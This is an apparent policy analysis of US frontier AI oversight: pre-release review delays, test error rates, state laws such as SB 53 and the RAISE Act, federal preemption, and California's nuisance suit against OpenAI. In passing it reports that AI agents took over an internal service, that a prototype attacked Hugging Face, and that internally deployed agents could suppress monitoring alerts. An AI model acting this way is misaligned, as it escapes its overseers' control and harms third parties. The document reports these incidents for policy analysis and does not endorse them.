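Speaker Mike Johnson argues that companies can police themselves and that the United States would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium on AI development. Unlike a moratorium, a short review would let development continue. If a developer finishes a model every three months and officials take a month to review each one, every model comes out a month late. The delay does not grow, because the developer trains the next model during the review, so new models still come out three months apart. In practice the delay might grow a little, because developers learn from customers and need their money.

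The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the frontier. A month's wait would shorten the frontier developers' lead in products on sale, and a ten-month review like the FDA's could eliminate it. Johnson's argument is therefore much more convincing against an open-ended licence than against a review with a deadline.

But if developers could automatically release a model once the review deadline passed, Congress could make the review meaningless by underfunding it. Epoch AI's projections imply developers will release about 170 models above 10^26 operations between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030, or about 57 a year. If each review took 30 days, CAISI would be reviewing an average of nearly five models at a time. It has completed about two evaluations a month so far. Requiring review only for models with certain abilities would reduce the load, but officials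 would have to decide which models to exempt before testing them.

### Whether the tests are good enough

A test that is useful for research may still be too unreliable to decide whether a model can be released. Suppose that 10 of 200 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 19 of the 190 safe ones. Officials who blocked all 27 flagged models would be wrong about 19 of them, or about 70 per cent, and would clear 2 dangerous models.

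The same test would still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely. It would narrow 200 models to 27, and a second, slower examination could clear most of those flagged by mistake. A law could therefore extend the review briefly after a worrying result, and block release only if officials can reproduce the dangerous behaviour. Cyber tests are already good enough for this, but tests for biological uplift or for a model's intentions mostly aren't.

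OpenAI would wait until CAISI has enough expertise before making evaluations mandatory. But CAISI might never be declared ready, because each new generation of models makes the old tests obsolete. Congress could avoid this by requiring evaluations for hacking first and adding other dangers as the tests improve.

### Large and small developers

Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an audit and its support staff cost $3 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.6 per cent of its revenue on them, but one with $10 million would spend 30 per cent. Critics can also point out that the best-known plans for mandatory testing come from two of the largest developers.

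The usual remedy is to exempt small companies or ask less of them, as the FRONTIER Act does. Its cosponsor Scott Franklin says it covers only a handful of companies. Such an exemption can miss dangerous models, because a small developer can now produce one by training it on a larger model's answers. A free government test for small companies would be fairer than no test, although taxpayers would pay for it.

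Another OpenAI proposal, which deserves more suspicion, would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This is a sensible security measure, but a newcomer that could not get a place in the evaluation queue would lose government customers to companies that already had a place. Any law that requires an evaluation before a sale should therefore give every developer the right to request one.

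The present arrangement is hardly better for small companies, since the White House briefed the biggest ones on a framework that most others have not read. A statute would at least make the rules public.

### Political bargaining and speech

An official who can hold back a product worth billions of dollars can ask for something in return for approving it, such as a job for an ally, a lower price for the Pentagon or more favorable answers about the president. Some people worry about the last of these because they think officials could use review to control speech. Their fear has some basis, because Trump's July 2025 order on federal purchasing already requires the language models that agencies buy to meet its standard of "ideological neutrality". Officials could try to apply a similar standard to models for the public.

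This danger exists even without mandatory review. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 for 13 days without any statutory review, and Anthropic made promises to the Commerce Department, the detailed terms of which are still secret. A law could leave officials less room to bargain than they have now by limiting tests to named dangers, requiring written reasons, setting a deadline and letting a judge review the evidence promptly.

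The effect of a mandatory review law would depend largely on its wording. A statute would be worse than the present system if it let the Commerce Secretary block any model "contrary to the national interest" and shielded the decision from judges, because a company could no longer argue in court that officials had exceeded their powers. OpenAI's refusal to give CAISI a veto reduces the temptation to bargain, but it leaves CAISI without the power that would matter most in an emergency.

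Trahan says her bill would take the job away from the national security agencies and give it to the Commerce Department, which would do it "out in the open". Openness would help, but the Commerce Secretary also serves the president and signed the letter to Anthropic.

### Whether release is the right moment

A review before release would not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. In June, a month before the attack, OpenAI had acknowledged that evaluations triggered by deployment "may not provide governments with sufficient visibility". Its plan adds periodic assessments by certified outsiders, covering internal deployments, model security and progress towards AI that improves itself.

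However, the plan's incident reports cover only "deployed models". If that means models available to customers, OpenAI would not have had to report what its prototype did, though it might have had to report GPT-5.6 Sol's role.

Review before release is still the last chance to stop an open-weight model. Release is also easy to define, whereas internal use often begins gradually, with a few engineers trying an unfinished model. Regular inspections therefore suit internal deployment better than a single review before it starts. The coalition's demand for examination before any internal deployment would be hard to enforce unless Congress defined which uses count. A sensible trigger might be when a model can run for hours with access to the company's code or the internet.

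### What California and New York require

State law already covers some of this ground. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. It counts later rounds of training towards the total, which BIS's proposed federal rule did not clearly do. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
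- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. It cannot use the law to stop a release, and it doesn't test models itself.

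The third duty gives California regular information about internal deployment that no federal rule provides. The state may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to. But the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or a theft of weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could have argued that it was not reportable.

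New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The shorter deadline could be important. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that had counted as an incident, the report would have been due in California on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and in New York on 8 July, three days before the attack began.

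The laws also affect people outside the two states, since a company can't sensibly write a separate safety framework for each state. A law firm's analysis on JD Supra says that many see SB 53 as setting a de facto standard. OpenAI wants Congress to copy the parts that these laws share with a similar one in Illinois. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) calls this approach "reverse federalism".

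### Attempts to displace state law

In 2025 Congress considered pausing state AI laws while putting almost nothing in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from a budget bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, and supporters then tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* says Trump turned to an executive order only after such attempts had failed.

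The order, number 14365, dates from 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order uses other federal powers against laws the administration considers too burdensome:

- The Attorney General sets up a task force to challenge them in court.
- The Commerce Department lists them and withholds some broadband funding from the states concerned.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard that would override them.
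- The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers.

FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) notes that the order also told two White House advisers to recommend a uniform national law. That instruction led to the March 2026 framework. None of these measures clearly defeats SB 53. A duty to publish a safety plan does not make a model give false answers, and a state can choose to give up the broadband money. The government would need to persuade a court that SB 53 conflicts with an existing federal statute or burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

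Congress could displace the law much more securely. The March framework would stop states from regulating AI development, and Obernolte and Trahan's proposal would do so for three years. The time limit gives Congress a reason to revisit the issue, because states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. But if a federal agency enforced the new duties weakly during those three years, California could not step in.

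OpenAI accepts federal law overriding state law only for the risks that a strong federal law would cover. The coalition wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Cantwell is between the two, objecting to an override if the federal standard is too weak. A single rule is cheaper for developers to follow than several, but the main benefit of separate state laws for the public is that one government can act when another is unwilling.

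### Suing after the harm

Some people would rather hold developers liable for harm than have officials try to predict it before release. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability requires no government test or pass mark, and it makes the company that knows the model best pay for its carelessness. But it works poorly for catastrophes. A company with $50 billion in assets cannot pay for $500 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent damage on that scale. Victims may also struggle to prove which model a hacker used.

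A state can sue an AI developer before the most serious harm occurs. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which endangered the public and amounts to a "public nuisance" under state law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), and alleges that inadequate safeguards led to it, according to the Los Angeles Times.

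If Bonta wins, a judge could require measures that no federal official clearly has the power to order, such as better isolation of test environments or monitoring of every training run. Each side in a civil case can also demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, so the state could obtain e-mails about what OpenAI's managers knew in early July, which a review of a finished model would not reveal.

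The nuisance claim is uncertain. California cities and counties used the same theory against lead paint manufacturers and obtained a $305 million settlement in 2019, but the case took 19 years. In 2021 a California judge rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI can argue that the attack did limited damage to one company and did not harm the public. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive may be easier to prove, because a court can compare what the company said with what it did.

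OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. Bonta used some of the company's disclosures against it, including its October finding that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may take this as a reason to publish less. A law requiring the same disclosures from every developer would reduce that risk, since developers could no longer choose to withhold them.

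Congress could also limit such suits. Bills that override state AI laws often exempt general laws that apply to every business, such as public nuisance law. But a judge who used nuisance law to tell OpenAI how to train its models would in effect be regulating AI development, and OpenAI would probably argue that a federal override forbade the order. A settlement would avoid that argument and could commit OpenAI to outside testing before each release, but it would bind only OpenAI.
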